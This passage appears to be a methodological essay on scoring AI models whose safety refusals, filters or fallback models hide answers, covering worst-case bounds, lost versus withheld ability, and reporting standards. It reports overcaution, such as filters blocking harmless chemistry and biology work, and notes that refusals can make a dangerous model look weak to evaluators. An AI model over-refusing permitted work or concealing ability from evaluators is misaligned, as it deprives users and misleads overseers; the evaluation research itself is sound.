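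That matches the result with the filter off in the earlier example, but both sets of numbers are invented, so the match is no evidence that the method works. The prediction depends on a single ability that governs both ordinary and sensitive items. If safety training had damaged only the model's virology, its scores on the ordinary items would not reflect the damage, and the prediction would be too high. This is a serious weakness for measuring lost capability, because selective damage is one of the things an evaluator wants to find. Qu and colleagues list the single ability as a limitation and have also written a version with several abilities.

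They tested their method on incomplete simulated results, by default for 1,000 models and 1,000 items. In one simulation they removed up to 80% of the results completely at random, and they listed safety refusals, slow connections and rate limits as causes of such gaps. Treating refusals as random doesn't fit the evidence from Fable 5.1, whose refusals closely followed the subject matter.

In a harder and more relevant simulation, Qu and colleagues hid every wrong answer to some randomly chosen items, to imitate questions that trigger safety mechanisms or that models can't handle. The widely used statistics package mirt produced no estimates from these data, but their own method still recovered the rank order of the models well.

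This is encouraging for leaderboards but is weak evidence about capability loss. The simulation hid all the models' wrong answers in the same way, whereas a real safeguard hides one model's right and wrong answers on a whole subject. The simulated models also did have a single ability, because Qu and colleagues generated the data that way. Even a method that ranks models correctly can get the size of a loss wrong.

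### Fable 5.1 on two benchmarks

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to calculate worst-case bounds for a real model. Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 with two weaker models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, as fallbacks. For two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SRE Bench (site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running), it published the number of tasks that used a fallback, the score with fallback answers included, and the score with those tasks counted as failures. The numbers of solved tasks below were calculated from the published percentages.

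| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 267 | 262 |
| Tasks that used fallback | 23 (8.6%) | 195 (74.4%) |
| Solved by Fable 5.1 alone | 211 | 28 |
| Solved with fallback | 16 | 32 |
| Score with fallback tasks as failures (lower bound) | 79.03% | 10.69% |
| As-delivered score | 85.02% | 22.90% |
| Score on untouched tasks only | 86.5% | 41.8% |
| Score with all fallback tasks as successes (upper bound) | 87.6% | 85.1% |

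If Fable 5.1 had done every Terminal-Bench task itself, it would have scored between 79.0% and 87.6%. A rival that refused nothing would therefore be better at this benchmark if it scored 92% and worse if it scored 75%, whatever the missing results were. It is reasonable to assume that Fable 5.1 would have solved at least as many of the 23 diverted tasks as the weaker models did. That assumption raises the lower bound to 85.0% and narrows the range to 2.6 points.

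On SRE Bench the range runs from 10.7% to 85.1%, and the same assumption raises the lower end only to 22.9%. The 41.8% score on untouched tasks is no better as an estimate, since it covers only the 67 tasks that the filters didn't divert. For that rate to hold across the benchmark, Fable 5.1 would have had to solve about 82 of the 195 diverted tasks, while the runs with fallback solved 32. A stronger model might solve that many, or it might not if the filters diverted the harder tasks, and the published counts aren't enough to tell which.

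Vals AI gives a margin of ±2.60 points for the as-delivered SRE Bench score. That margin reflects chance variation between tasks and is much smaller than the 74-point worst-case range created by the diverted tasks. A benchmark ten times as large would cut the margin to about ±0.8 points, but at the same fallback rate the worst-case range would still be 74 points wide.

The number of diverted tasks is essential here because it can't be worked out from the two scores alone. Vals AI also reports that the score on Legal Research Bench fell from 55.29% to 54.33% when fallback tasks counted as failures, but it doesn't give the number of such tasks. The 1-point drop reflects only the diverted tasks that ended in success, so it doesn't show how often fallback happened. On SRE Bench the score dropped 12 points, but the share of tasks diverted was six times as large.

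### Bounds and imputation in published evaluations

Few AI evaluations publish worst-case bounds, but Bellibatlu and colleagues did in their test of language models as judges. They asked each judge the same question in two wordings and measured how often the verdicts agreed. Claude Sonnet refused so many COVID-related items that 130 of 500 pairs could not be compared. They concluded that its true agreement rate was between 48.6% and 74.6%, and preferred publishing this range to a single figure that depended on an assumption nobody could check.

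The width of the range is right, since 130 is 26% of 500. Its position is less certain, because it implies that the verdicts agreed in 243 of the other 370 pairs, or 66%, while agreement is 58.4% in the paper's main results. The two calculations may have treated unreadable replies differently.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also compared three Claude judges on the 187 of 250 items that all three answered under both wordings. The estimates changed by less than 0.01, so the judges did not differ merely because they answered different items. This check can't show what Sonnet would have done with the items it refused. It would also miss the effect of rewording on refusals, because rewording sometimes changed whether a judge answered and the check includes only items answered under both wordings.

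*GYROval*, the test of cultural values, repeated its analysis under 48 combinations of rules. Its main result was how well the rankings of 20 models agreed across conditions, scored from 0 to 1. Replacing missing replies with the most common answer changed this score by at most 0.0051.

That is reassuring, but the check covered only items that a model sometimes failed to answer, not those it never answered. In the English test, 2,658 replies were missing and the researchers filled in 1,518. The remaining 1,140 match the paper's count of 38 cases in which a model gave no usable reply to an item in any of its 30 runs (38 × 30 = 1,140). In those cases, there was no most common answer to copy. There were few such items. The worst-affected models had no usable reply to 11 of 225 items, so even worst-case bounds on their scores would be only about 5 points wide.

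### Paired tests and repeated runs

Chance adds to the uncertainty from refusals. Comparing the models item by item reduces the chance part. Suppose the 80 common items in the original example divide like this:

| | Safer model right | Safer model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model right | 66 | 6 |
| Original model wrong | 2 | 6 |

Only the 8 items on which the models differ carry information about which is better. If $b$ is the number that only the original model got right, $c$ the number that only the safer model got right, and $n$ the number of common items, the standard error of the difference is

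$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{8-0.2}}{80} \approx 3.5 \text{ points}.$$

The 95% interval for the 5-point loss runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 12. Treating the two scores as independent would give a wider interval, from a gain of 5 to a loss of 15. Under McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results of this kind, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 2 would arise by chance about 29% of the time if the models were equally good. The data are therefore compatible with no loss and with a fairly large one.

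Running each item several times helps less than it seems to. *GYROval* gave most of its models the 225 items 30 times each, which produced 6,750 replies per model, but the models nearly always repeated themselves. If $\rho$ is the correlation between replies to the same item and $m$ is the number of runs, the replies are worth only

$$\frac{6{,}750}{1+\rho\,(m-1)} = \frac{6{,}750}{1+0.985 \times 29} \approx 228$$

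independent ones, using the median correlation in the study. That is barely more than the number of items.

Counting every reply separately can produce false findings. *GYROval* compared 11 models in English and Russian on two scales, for 22 comparisons. After correction for multiple tests, 11 of the differences were statistically significant when every reply was counted separately, but none were when replies were first averaged by item. Averaging by item is the right analysis for a claim about questions in general. Vals AI's 267 Terminal-Bench tasks are probably three runs of the benchmark's 89 tasks, so by the same logic they are equivalent to somewhere between 89 and 267 independent tasks.

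Repeated runs are still useful for refusals because they reveal items that a model refuses only sometimes. The evaluator then needs a rule for combining the runs. If a model answers an item correctly twice and refuses it three times, the item scores 0.4 when refusals count as failures and 1 when they are left out.

### Testing a claim of "no meaningful loss"

On the common items, the safer model fails a non-inferiority test with the 8-point margin used earlier, because the interval extends to a loss of about 12 points. If the models kept differing at the same rate, the developer would need about 420 common items for a 5-point loss to pass the test.

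That test covers only the answered items. To include the refused ones without assuming anything about them, an evaluator can apply the margin to the largest loss that the worst-case bounds allow. If the original model refused nothing, this is the loss measured with refusals scored as failures. In the example it is 12 points, with a 95% interval from about 4.5 to 19.5. The claim fails again, but the data don't prove that the loss exceeds 8 points either.

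Bellibatlu and colleagues had a similarly inconclusive result. They had decided, but only after seeing the first judge's results, that a change in agreement smaller than 0.02 would not matter in practice. Rewording the relevance questions lowered agreement by 0.034 on average, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.06 after allowing for the tendency of models from the same company to behave alike. They could not show that the effect was large enough to matter, and they also declined to report that there was no effect.

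They also calculated the smallest effect that each comparison could detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 times the standard error. In 36 of 87 comparisons, the measured effect was smaller than that, and they called those results uninformative rather than evidence of no effect. For the 80 common items in the example, the smallest detectable loss is about 10 points, more than the 8-point margin.

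## Telling lost ability from withheld ability

A model's score can drop because the model has lost an ability and would fail the task even if it tried. It can also drop because the ability is still there but withheld, either by training that taught the model to decline or by a filter that stops the answer. Even an exact figure for the drop doesn't show which happened.

In the 100-item example, the original model gets 8 of the 20 sensitive items right, and the safer model refuses all 20. Suppose two developers each build a safer model that does this. If the models didn't refuse, one would still get the same 8 right and the other would get none. If both get 68 of the 80 ordinary items right, each has an answered-only score of 85% and a refusal-as-failure score of 68%, so neither score distinguishes them.

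The difference matters to anyone who can change the safeguards. A developer can restore withheld ability for an approved biologist by changing a setting, whereas lost ability comes back only with more training. Someone who steals the model may also be able to restore what was withheld.

### What a filter withholds

The cleanest test is to run one model with its filters on and then off, which applies the hypothetical strategy to a filter. Both runs use the same weights, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so lost ability can't explain a gap between the scores. The runs also need the same prompts, harness and model version, because a change in any of these could be mistaken for an effect of the filter. The model's own refusals remain when the filters are off, so the unfiltered score can still understate the model's ability.

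A filter leaves the model intact, so its only drawbacks are the answers it blocks and the computing it needs. Anthropic measured both for its Constitutional Classifiers, using requests that people send in ordinary use. It trains these filters on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what Claude may discuss.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai because its designers had prioritized robustness. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, increased computing costs by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only 19 additional refusals, so sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points.

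The newest figures are much lower. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a classifier that needs very little computing checks the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. They tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, running it alongside the live service. About 5.5% of queries went to the larger classifier, and 0.05% were flagged for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to computing if it ran on Claude Opus 4.0's traffic.

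Anthropic calls this an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the comparison table in *Constitutional Classifiers++* lists 0.073% for the previous generation, which would make the drop about a third. The systems behind the two older figures covered different weapons and guarded different models, so neither is an ideal baseline. The table also gives a lower rate, 0.036%, for an intermediate version, so the final version's clearest improvement over it is that it needs about one-eighth as much computing.

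All these rates are averages over everyone's requests, and chemists fare much worse. The 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers blocked harmless requests at very different rates:

| Requests | Blocked by the classifiers |
| --- | --- |
| Random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38% (added to Claude's own refusals) |
| Users' chemistry questions | 3.4% (added to Claude's own refusals) |
| Chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark | 1.50% |
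| Chemistry questions in GPQA | 26.05% |

Claude had already refused 3.6% of the users' chemistry questions, so the classifiers nearly doubled the number of unanswered questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same robustness.

The 0.05% figure also predates Fable 5, whose filters cover far more subjects, so it is a poor guide to what users of that model experience. To convert a refusal rate into a loss of capability, an evaluator would have to know how many of the blocked answers would have been right.

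### Ordinary tasks before and after safety training

Safety training changes the model's weights, so it can destroy ability as well as hide it. Researchers test for this by comparing checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, from before and after safety training. The two checkpoints share the same earlier training. The main weakness of this comparison is that any further training can have side effects, even if it has nothing to do with safety.

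Huang and colleagues used it to measure their "safety tax". They took three reasoning models built from the same base model and trained each on harmful requests paired with refusals, using two sets of examples. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before it refuses. In DirectRefusal, its reasoning is always the single sentence "I should not answer this question!" The table gives the results for s1.1-32B, with harmful answers counted over 1,000 harmful prompts.

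| Version of the model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain as well | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal instead | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |

These are ordinary mathematics and science questions, which a model has little reason to refuse, so the lower scores look like a large loss of ability. With DirectRefusal, the model even scored below the base model on all three tests.

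Some of the ability that seems lost may still be there. Huang and colleagues report accuracy without separating refusals from wrong answers. A model trained on 1,000 examples of one-sentence reasoning may have learned to stop reasoning early, or to decline algebra problems. Counting the refusals and measuring the length of the reasoning on each benchmark would help show whether the ability is lost or withheld.

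One of their sample replies looks more like a real loss of ability, though a single reply is weak evidence. They asked s1.1-32B for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, and it gave one after long reasoning. After SafeChain training, it still tried to answer, but it reasoned more briefly and answered that no such word existed.

It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from safety training in particular. When Huang and colleagues trained another of the models, LIMO32B, on SafeChain, its GPQA score fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. This is hard to call a trade-off, because the model lost accuracy without becoming safer. Five passes over any 1,000 narrow examples might have done similar harm, but the study has no comparison group trained for the same time on harmless examples to test this. In its definition, *SAVeR$^2$*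 also attributes the whole drop from the earlier checkpoint to safety training.

The third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, lost only 1 point on GPQA after SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggest the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so the examples were close to the third model's usual style. Reasoning length probably isn't the whole explanation, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites later work in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and accuracy. It also cites a method that leaves the parameters most important for reasoning unchanged during safety training. Huang and colleagues used only supervised training and warn that reinforcement learning might give different results.

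Outsiders who can't get a developer's checkpoints sometimes compare a released model with a less restricted version that someone else has made from it. David and Gervais (2026) show that this can be misleading in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*. They ran four such pairs on 30 small, authorised security tasks. The less restricted version of Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 14.0% of runs and the standard version in 0.7%. This gap isn't strong evidence of withheld ability, because the standard version hadn't refused anything in those runs and the less restricted one was also much better at ordinary coding. With Qwen2.5-Coder, the standard version succeeded in 5.3% of runs and the less restricted one in 2.0%. The less restricted Llama 3.1 mostly failed to use the tools properly. The changes made to these models evidently affected more than their willingness to answer.

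David and Gervais set four conditions for blaming a performance gap on safety training. The less restricted model must do better, the standard model must refuse or omit more, the losses must occur at steps specific to security work, and ordinary coding tasks must not show a similar gap. The Gemma pairs did not meet the last condition.

### The "alignment veto"

Huang and colleagues looked for damage on questions a model should answer. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, looked at questions that models often refuse, and argue that the knowledge remains in the model. They use the term "alignment veto" for cases where a model has formed an accurate answer but its safety training stops it from giving it.

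They tested 26 models on 864 survey questions about values, for 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, and compared the replies with 1.53 million human responses. They sorted the questions into three tiers by how likely safety training was to affect them. There were 47 benign questions, such as how important family is, and 788 moderate ones. The other 29 were sensitive, on subjects such as domestic violence, religious tolerance and the acceptance of LGBTQ people. If $\hat y$ is the model's answer, $y$ the average human answer in that country, and $y_{\min}$ and $y_{\max}$ the ends of the answer scale, the accuracy score is

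$$1-\frac{|\hat y-y|}{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}.$$

The models with full instruction training refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of benign ones. Zahraei and colleagues call this 11.5-point difference the "safety tax", but Huang and colleagues used that name for the loss of accuracy.

Their main evidence about training comes from models whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3, the results on sensitive questions were:

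| Training stage | Refused | Accuracy on accepted questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| Supervised training on example answers | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Training on preferred answers | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

Refusals nearly quadrupled over the last three rows, while accuracy on accepted questions rose and then held steady. Zahraei and colleagues infer that alignment behaves like "a learned output filter" and doesn't damage the model's knowledge. The base model's 20.5% refusal rate doesn't fit a steady rise in refusals, but a model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may fail to answer for reasons unrelated to safety.

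The inference has a serious gap, because accuracy is scored only on the questions the model accepted, and that selection changes from row to row. Since the score for any question must lie between 0 and 1, we can bound what the model would have scored if it had answered every sensitive question: between 0.545 and 0.731 before reinforcement learning, and between 0.429 and 0.786 afterwards. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, could therefore have lowered accuracy by as much as 0.30 or raised it by as much as 0.24.

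Those extremes are unlikely, but a moderate hidden loss is easy to construct. Suppose the final model refuses everything the previous checkpoint refused, plus another 17.1% of the questions, and the previous checkpoint scored only 0.50 on those extra questions. The previous checkpoint must then have scored about 0.715 on the questions that both answer. The final model scores 0.667 on them, a loss of nearly 0.05, although the accuracy in the table has barely moved.

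Zahraei and colleagues compared four checkpoints of the smaller OLMo-3 7B on only the questions that all four answered. Accuracy rose from 0.513 for the base model to 0.581 after training on preferred answers. This comparison removes the selection problem and is good evidence against broad damage. But it starts from the base model, so a large gain from learning to answer questions at all could outweigh a smaller loss later. It also leaves out every question that any checkpoint refused, where lost knowledge would be hardest to see.

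When a model starts to refuse a question, it still gives some probability to each possible answer. Zahraei and colleagues rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1 and calculated the average answer they implied. On sensitive questions, these implied answers scored 0.718, while the answers models gave without refusing scored 0.690. The implied answers were more accurate in 19 of the 23 models that had gone through alignment training.

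This is better evidence, since it covers questions the models refused. But the two scores come from different questions, and the refused ones may have been easier to get right. The measure may also favor the unspoken answers. If people in a country average 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 4, a model that answers "2" scores 0.87, while probabilities that average 2.4 score perfectly. This advantage is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the gap didn't appear on the moderate questions, and the unspoken answers also matched the full spread of human responses more closely.

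Mislabelled refusals don't explain the gap either. Human reviewers found that 136 of 500 replies labelled as refusals contained an answer, often after a long disclaimer. When Zahraei and colleagues excluded such replies, the gap between refused and accepted questions grew slightly.

Two other results limit the claim more. When three AI judges picked out a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, the average gap in accuracy disappeared. Zahraei and colleagues reply that safety training targets only a narrow set of topics. That is plausible, but it means the average gap depends on 29 questions they chose themselves. They also checked whether the unspoken answers matched the country named in the prompt better than other countries, and for most models the match was weak. Part of the hidden "knowledge" may therefore be a reasonable guess about the whole region.

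In further experiments, intervening on a model's internal activity could change whether it refused. When it stopped refusing, it gave the answer it had assigned the highest probability. This is the strongest sign that some answers are withheld, though one of the two experiments covered only 8 of the 29 questions in a single model.

The study gives decent evidence that models withhold some answers they could give, but much weaker evidence that training erased nothing. A model could lose half its knowledge of a subject and withhold the rest. A direct test would compare the unspoken answers to the same refused questions before and after each stage of training.

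The results by country also show how an answered-only score can mislead. Among the 16 countries, Palestine had the highest accuracy on sensitive questions (0.73) and also the highest refusal rate (35%). Someone who looked only at the answered questions would conclude that the models served Palestinians best.

### Harmless questions close to forbidden ones

Evaluators who can't change the model or its filters can instead ask harmless questions that need much the same knowledge as the dangerous ones. Good answers suggest that the model has the knowledge and is withholding it on the dangerous questions. This method keeps the model and its safeguards the same, but the harmless questions may be easier, test a different skill, or set off the safeguards too.

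It is common for a model to refuse so many legitimate tasks that too few answers remain to show much about its ability. In BioSecBench-Refusal, Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and harness on 61 legitimate biology tasks and 46 fictional ones that conceal a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones.

Evaluators may drop a model altogether when it leaves most questions unanswered. *GMP* (2026) tests content moderation, which requires a model to decide whether offensive posts break a set of rules. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b failed to respond to more than 90% of the items, often returning an empty reply, and the benchmark's main analysis leaves it out. Readers therefore can't tell from the ranking whether the model is unable to moderate posts or only unwilling, and a company looking for a moderation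 tool won't see that it fails in practice.

The pattern of refusals can itself reveal an ability. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless:

| Model | Toxin stand-ins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

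Opus 4.8's accuracy is measured only on the sequences it screened, which include just 29 of the toxin stand-ins. It refused the toxin stand-ins about four times as often as the harmless sequences, so the model, or a filter in front of it, could evidently distinguish many of them from the harmless ones. Counting all 89 refusals as failures would treat this as a lack of ability.

### When refusals make a dangerous model look weak

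Counting refusals as failures is usually strict when a test measures usefulness, but it is lenient when a test measures dangerous capability, because a low score is then reassuring. A model that knows how to make a weapon but refuses to explain it would score zero, the same as a model that knows nothing about weapons. The first model's score would be badly misleading if someone later stole the model or got past its safeguards.

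*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should test models before and after adding safeguards ("mitigations"). The first test shows what the model could do if the safeguards failed, and the second shows whether they work. A model may seem safe only because it isn't yet capable of much, in which case its safeguards may be too weak for its successor.

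Few developers had reported both kinds of test when the article appeared in July 2025. OpenAI had done so for its o1 model. Anthropic had reported tests of "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but none with safeguards, while Google had reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5.

Bowen and colleagues tried the idea on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with WMDP-Chem, a set of weapons-related chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied. The last column below shows a rough estimate of the score each model would get on the dangerous requests if refusals counted as failures. It assumes that a model is as accurate on the requests it accepts as on the harmless questions.

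| Model | Correct on harmless questions | Complied with dangerous requests | Implied refusal-as-failure score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | 35–38% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% | Under 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% | Under 8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% | Under 7% |

GPT-4o and o1 have about the same knowledge of chemistry, but GPT-4o would look at least three times as capable. o1 could also look no more dangerous than Gemini 1.5 Pro, despite having far more knowledge. Multiple-choice questions are only a rough proxy for the skill needed to make a weapon, and Bowen and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration, not a formal safety evaluation. They recommend giving government agencies access to models without safeguards so that nobody has to rely on such proxies.

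SecureBio had that kind of access to GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model that share an underlying checkpoint but have different safeguards. One benchmark tests whether an agent could defeat the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, a task the public model should always refuse.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Requests refused |
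| --- | --- |
| No biological safeguards in the model or around it | 0% |
| Filters off, first version | 2.1% |
| Filters off, updated version | 100% |
| Three versions with full public safeguards | 100% |

The version without safeguards scored 69.8%. Every version in the last two rows would score zero if refusals counted as failures, so someone who could test only the public model might conclude that it lacked the skill. The zero is still useful for measuring the safeguards, but not the model's ability.

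"Safeguards off" needs a precise description, because the two versions with filters off behaved differently. The first rarely refused, and after SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied the updated version. If SecureBio had received only that version, it would have seen 100% refusals. In some runs, the first version replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. This is neither a refusal nor full compliance, and SecureBio warns that such help could still apply to a harmful sequence.

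SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the score on multiple-choice and other knowledge tests. This avoids treating refusals as ignorance but brings back the selection problem. SecureBio says that such scores measure accuracy on the questions the model answered, not the help available to users under the public safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra got about 61% on a virology test on which the expert baseline is 21.6%. The four versions SecureBio plotted all scored between about 59% and 62%, which suggests that the choice of safeguards made little difference to accuracy on the questions they answered.

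Correcting for refusals gets harder as they become more common. SecureBio earlier found that another unreleased model matched the leading models on a protein-design test after this correction, but the model's high refusal rate limited further analysis.

A separate score is needed to measure how well the safeguards work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The safeguards therefore rarely blocked harmless work but let through about a third of the risky requests. These rates don't measure how good the answers were.

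Lost ability can also distort a safety score. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained small models on narrow tasks and then gave them 1,840 harmful prompts. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions carried that format over and answered the harmful prompts with a single letter. An automatic safety judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, so models that had only become less able to write a coherent answer appeared more dangerous.

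## What an evaluation affected by refusals should report

Publishing a few more counts would settle many of the open questions about Fable 5's scores. Medicine has had a standard for such counts since 1996, when a group of researchers published CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist for reports of randomised trials.

### How trials account for every participant

The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), lists 30 items that every trial report should contain. It opens with a remark by the statistician Douglas Altman: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". Authors have to define who is in each analysis and in which group, and explain how they handled missing data. They also have to report how many people were lost or excluded from each group after randomisation, and why, and separate planned analyses from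 those they added later.

The checklist comes with a standard chart, Hopewell and colleagues' *CONSORT 2025 flow diagram*. It starts with everyone the researchers assessed and subtracts those they excluded before randomisation. For each group, it then gives the number assigned to the treatment, the number who received it, the number lost or withdrawn, and the number analysed. A reader can add up the boxes and see whether anyone is missing. In the trial of surgery for narrowed neck arteries, the 15 surgical patients who died or had permanent deficits would have needed a separate box stating the reason.

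CONSORT doesn't tell researchers how to analyse a trial. A team could drop all 15 of those patients and still comply if it disclosed the exclusion. Hopewell and colleagues also warn against using the checklist to grade a trial's quality. They cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items. They concede that this can't prove the checklist caused the difference, and careful authors may prefer those journals.

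### What AI evaluators already disclose

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* lists six Claude models with filters that can decline a request, including the small Haiku 5.5.

Guidance for AI benchmarks partly overlaps with CONSORT. *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals*, from the research group tairc, recommends that evaluators report the model and how they accessed it, the date, the system prompt, the number of runs, the scoring method, the exclusions and the confidence intervals. It also recommends separating safety refusals from cases where a model lacks the evidence to answer. The list doesn't include the share of replies that came from a fallback model, or the range of scores possible given the unobserved answers.

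tairc also describes two NIST publications from early 2026. One is a draft guide to setting up, running and reporting automated benchmarks. The other separates a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its expected performance on similar questions. That distinction applies to refusal rates too.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, retries a failed request up to 30 times, reviews by hand any question that fails every time, and withholds results that persistent failures have damaged, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model's score may fall if every available service blocks a question, though the company considers the effect immaterial. That is probably true for most models, but it would not have been true of Fable 5 without a fallback, because the model's filters stopped about 8% of the tasks in the company's June index.

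Thirty retries could also hide an inconsistent filter if the software treats a block as a failed request. This shouldn't happen on Anthropic's API, which returns a block as a normal, successful response.

Artificial Analysis has made fallback easier to see. Its *All evaluations* leaderboard lists one entry as "Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback)", and its chart for the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index shows successes and safety blocks in separate colours. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1, it reported that fallback models supplied about 4% of the output tokens. A reader can't compare this share of tokens with the 8% of tasks for Fable 5, because a fallback model might write a short reply to a blocked question or most of a long project.

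Vals AI's reporting has also become more detailed. In June, it named four benchmarks that the fallback had mainly affected but did not say how many answers the fallback supplied. In September, it gave the number of fallback tasks for two of Fable 5.1's benchmarks, which made it possible to calculate worst-case bounds.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 has the clearest count of what happened to a model's trials. The model ran 324 trials on Toolathlon, a test of using office and business software. A fallback model did some or all of the work in 11 trials, and filters ended another 4, which Anthropic counted as failures. The score was 77.8%, or 252 successes. If the 11 fallback trials were also counted as failures, the score could be anywhere from 74.4% to 77.8%, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of them succeeded. The other Claude models in the same table ran with their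 filters off.

Other results in that card follow different rules. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task where a filter intervened. On ProgramBench, Anthropic reports 86.3% for the older Fable 5, although in June it reported no separate Fable 5 result because the filters blocked that kind of task. The card gives no count of fallbacks for ProgramBench, and readers can't tell whether Anthropic loosened the filters, switched them off for the test or let Opus 4.8 write the programs.

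### A proposed standard

The table lists nine things an evaluator should report. The middle column gives the closest existing practice, and the last column gives proposals that no organisation has yet adopted as a set.

| What to report | Closest existing practice | What the proposal adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The quantity, named before the run | CONSORT's prespecified outcomes | A rule for refusals, blocks and fallback answers |
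| A flow count | CONSORT's diagram; Anthropic's Toolathlon count | Separate lines for answered, refused, blocked, rerouted and failed for technical reasons |
| Refusal-as-failure and as-delivered scores, side by side | Vals AI's two scores for Fable 5 | Both scores for every model in the comparison |
| Any answered-only score, together with its coverage | CONSORT's number of participants analysed | A ban on publishing this score alone |
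| Refusal rates by topic | tairc's results by policy category | Topics fixed before the run |
| Bounds on the missing answers | The range that Bellibatlu and colleagues published for Claude Sonnet | Bounds whenever refusals could change the conclusion |
| Model, filter version, harness, date and fallback | tairc's list; Artificial Analysis's labels | A test that identifies an unnumbered filter |
| The detection rule and its error rate | tairc's disagreement rate | Separate rates for missed refusals and false alarms |
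| Item-level records | CONSORT's item on data sharing | Outcomes for every item, with dangerous text withheld |

The flow count should place each item in exactly one category, so that the categories add up to the total. If a filter blocks an item and a fallback model then answers it, the item counts as rerouted. The refusal-as-failure and as-delivered scores both use the total number of items as the denominator, so the difference between them is the fallback model's contribution.

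According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, refusals and blocks both carry the stop reason "refusal", and a separate category field shows which filter acted. That field can be empty, which Anthropic describes as normal and permanent for a refusal that fits no named policy area. Evaluators should count such cases as "refused or blocked, source unknown" instead of guessing.

A flow count can include only the interventions a provider reveals. Fable 5's safeguard on AI development was not visible in the model's replies until Anthropic agreed to make it so. Willison welcomed the change but argued that Anthropic should have dropped that category of refusals.

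Technical failures need to be reported separately because they can also change a score. On Toolathlon's public leaderboard, 11 of Opus 4.8's 324 runs produced nothing, and the benchmark's creators counted them as failures, which gave a score of 76.2%. Leaving those runs out would raise it to about 78.9%. It is best to rerun such items until a reply arrives, count any that still have no reply as failures for every model, and report how many there were.

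An evaluation that reports how often a topic or file type appears in refused runs should also report how often it appears across the whole benchmark. In LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, 40% of the runs that a filter stopped partway had opened an .h5ad file, a common format for data on individual cells. LatchBio doesn't give the share among runs that finished. If that share was also 40%, runs that opened these files were no more likely to be stopped than runs that didn't. The evaluation should also report which harness it used, since refusal rates on LatchBio's benchmarks varied with the harness.

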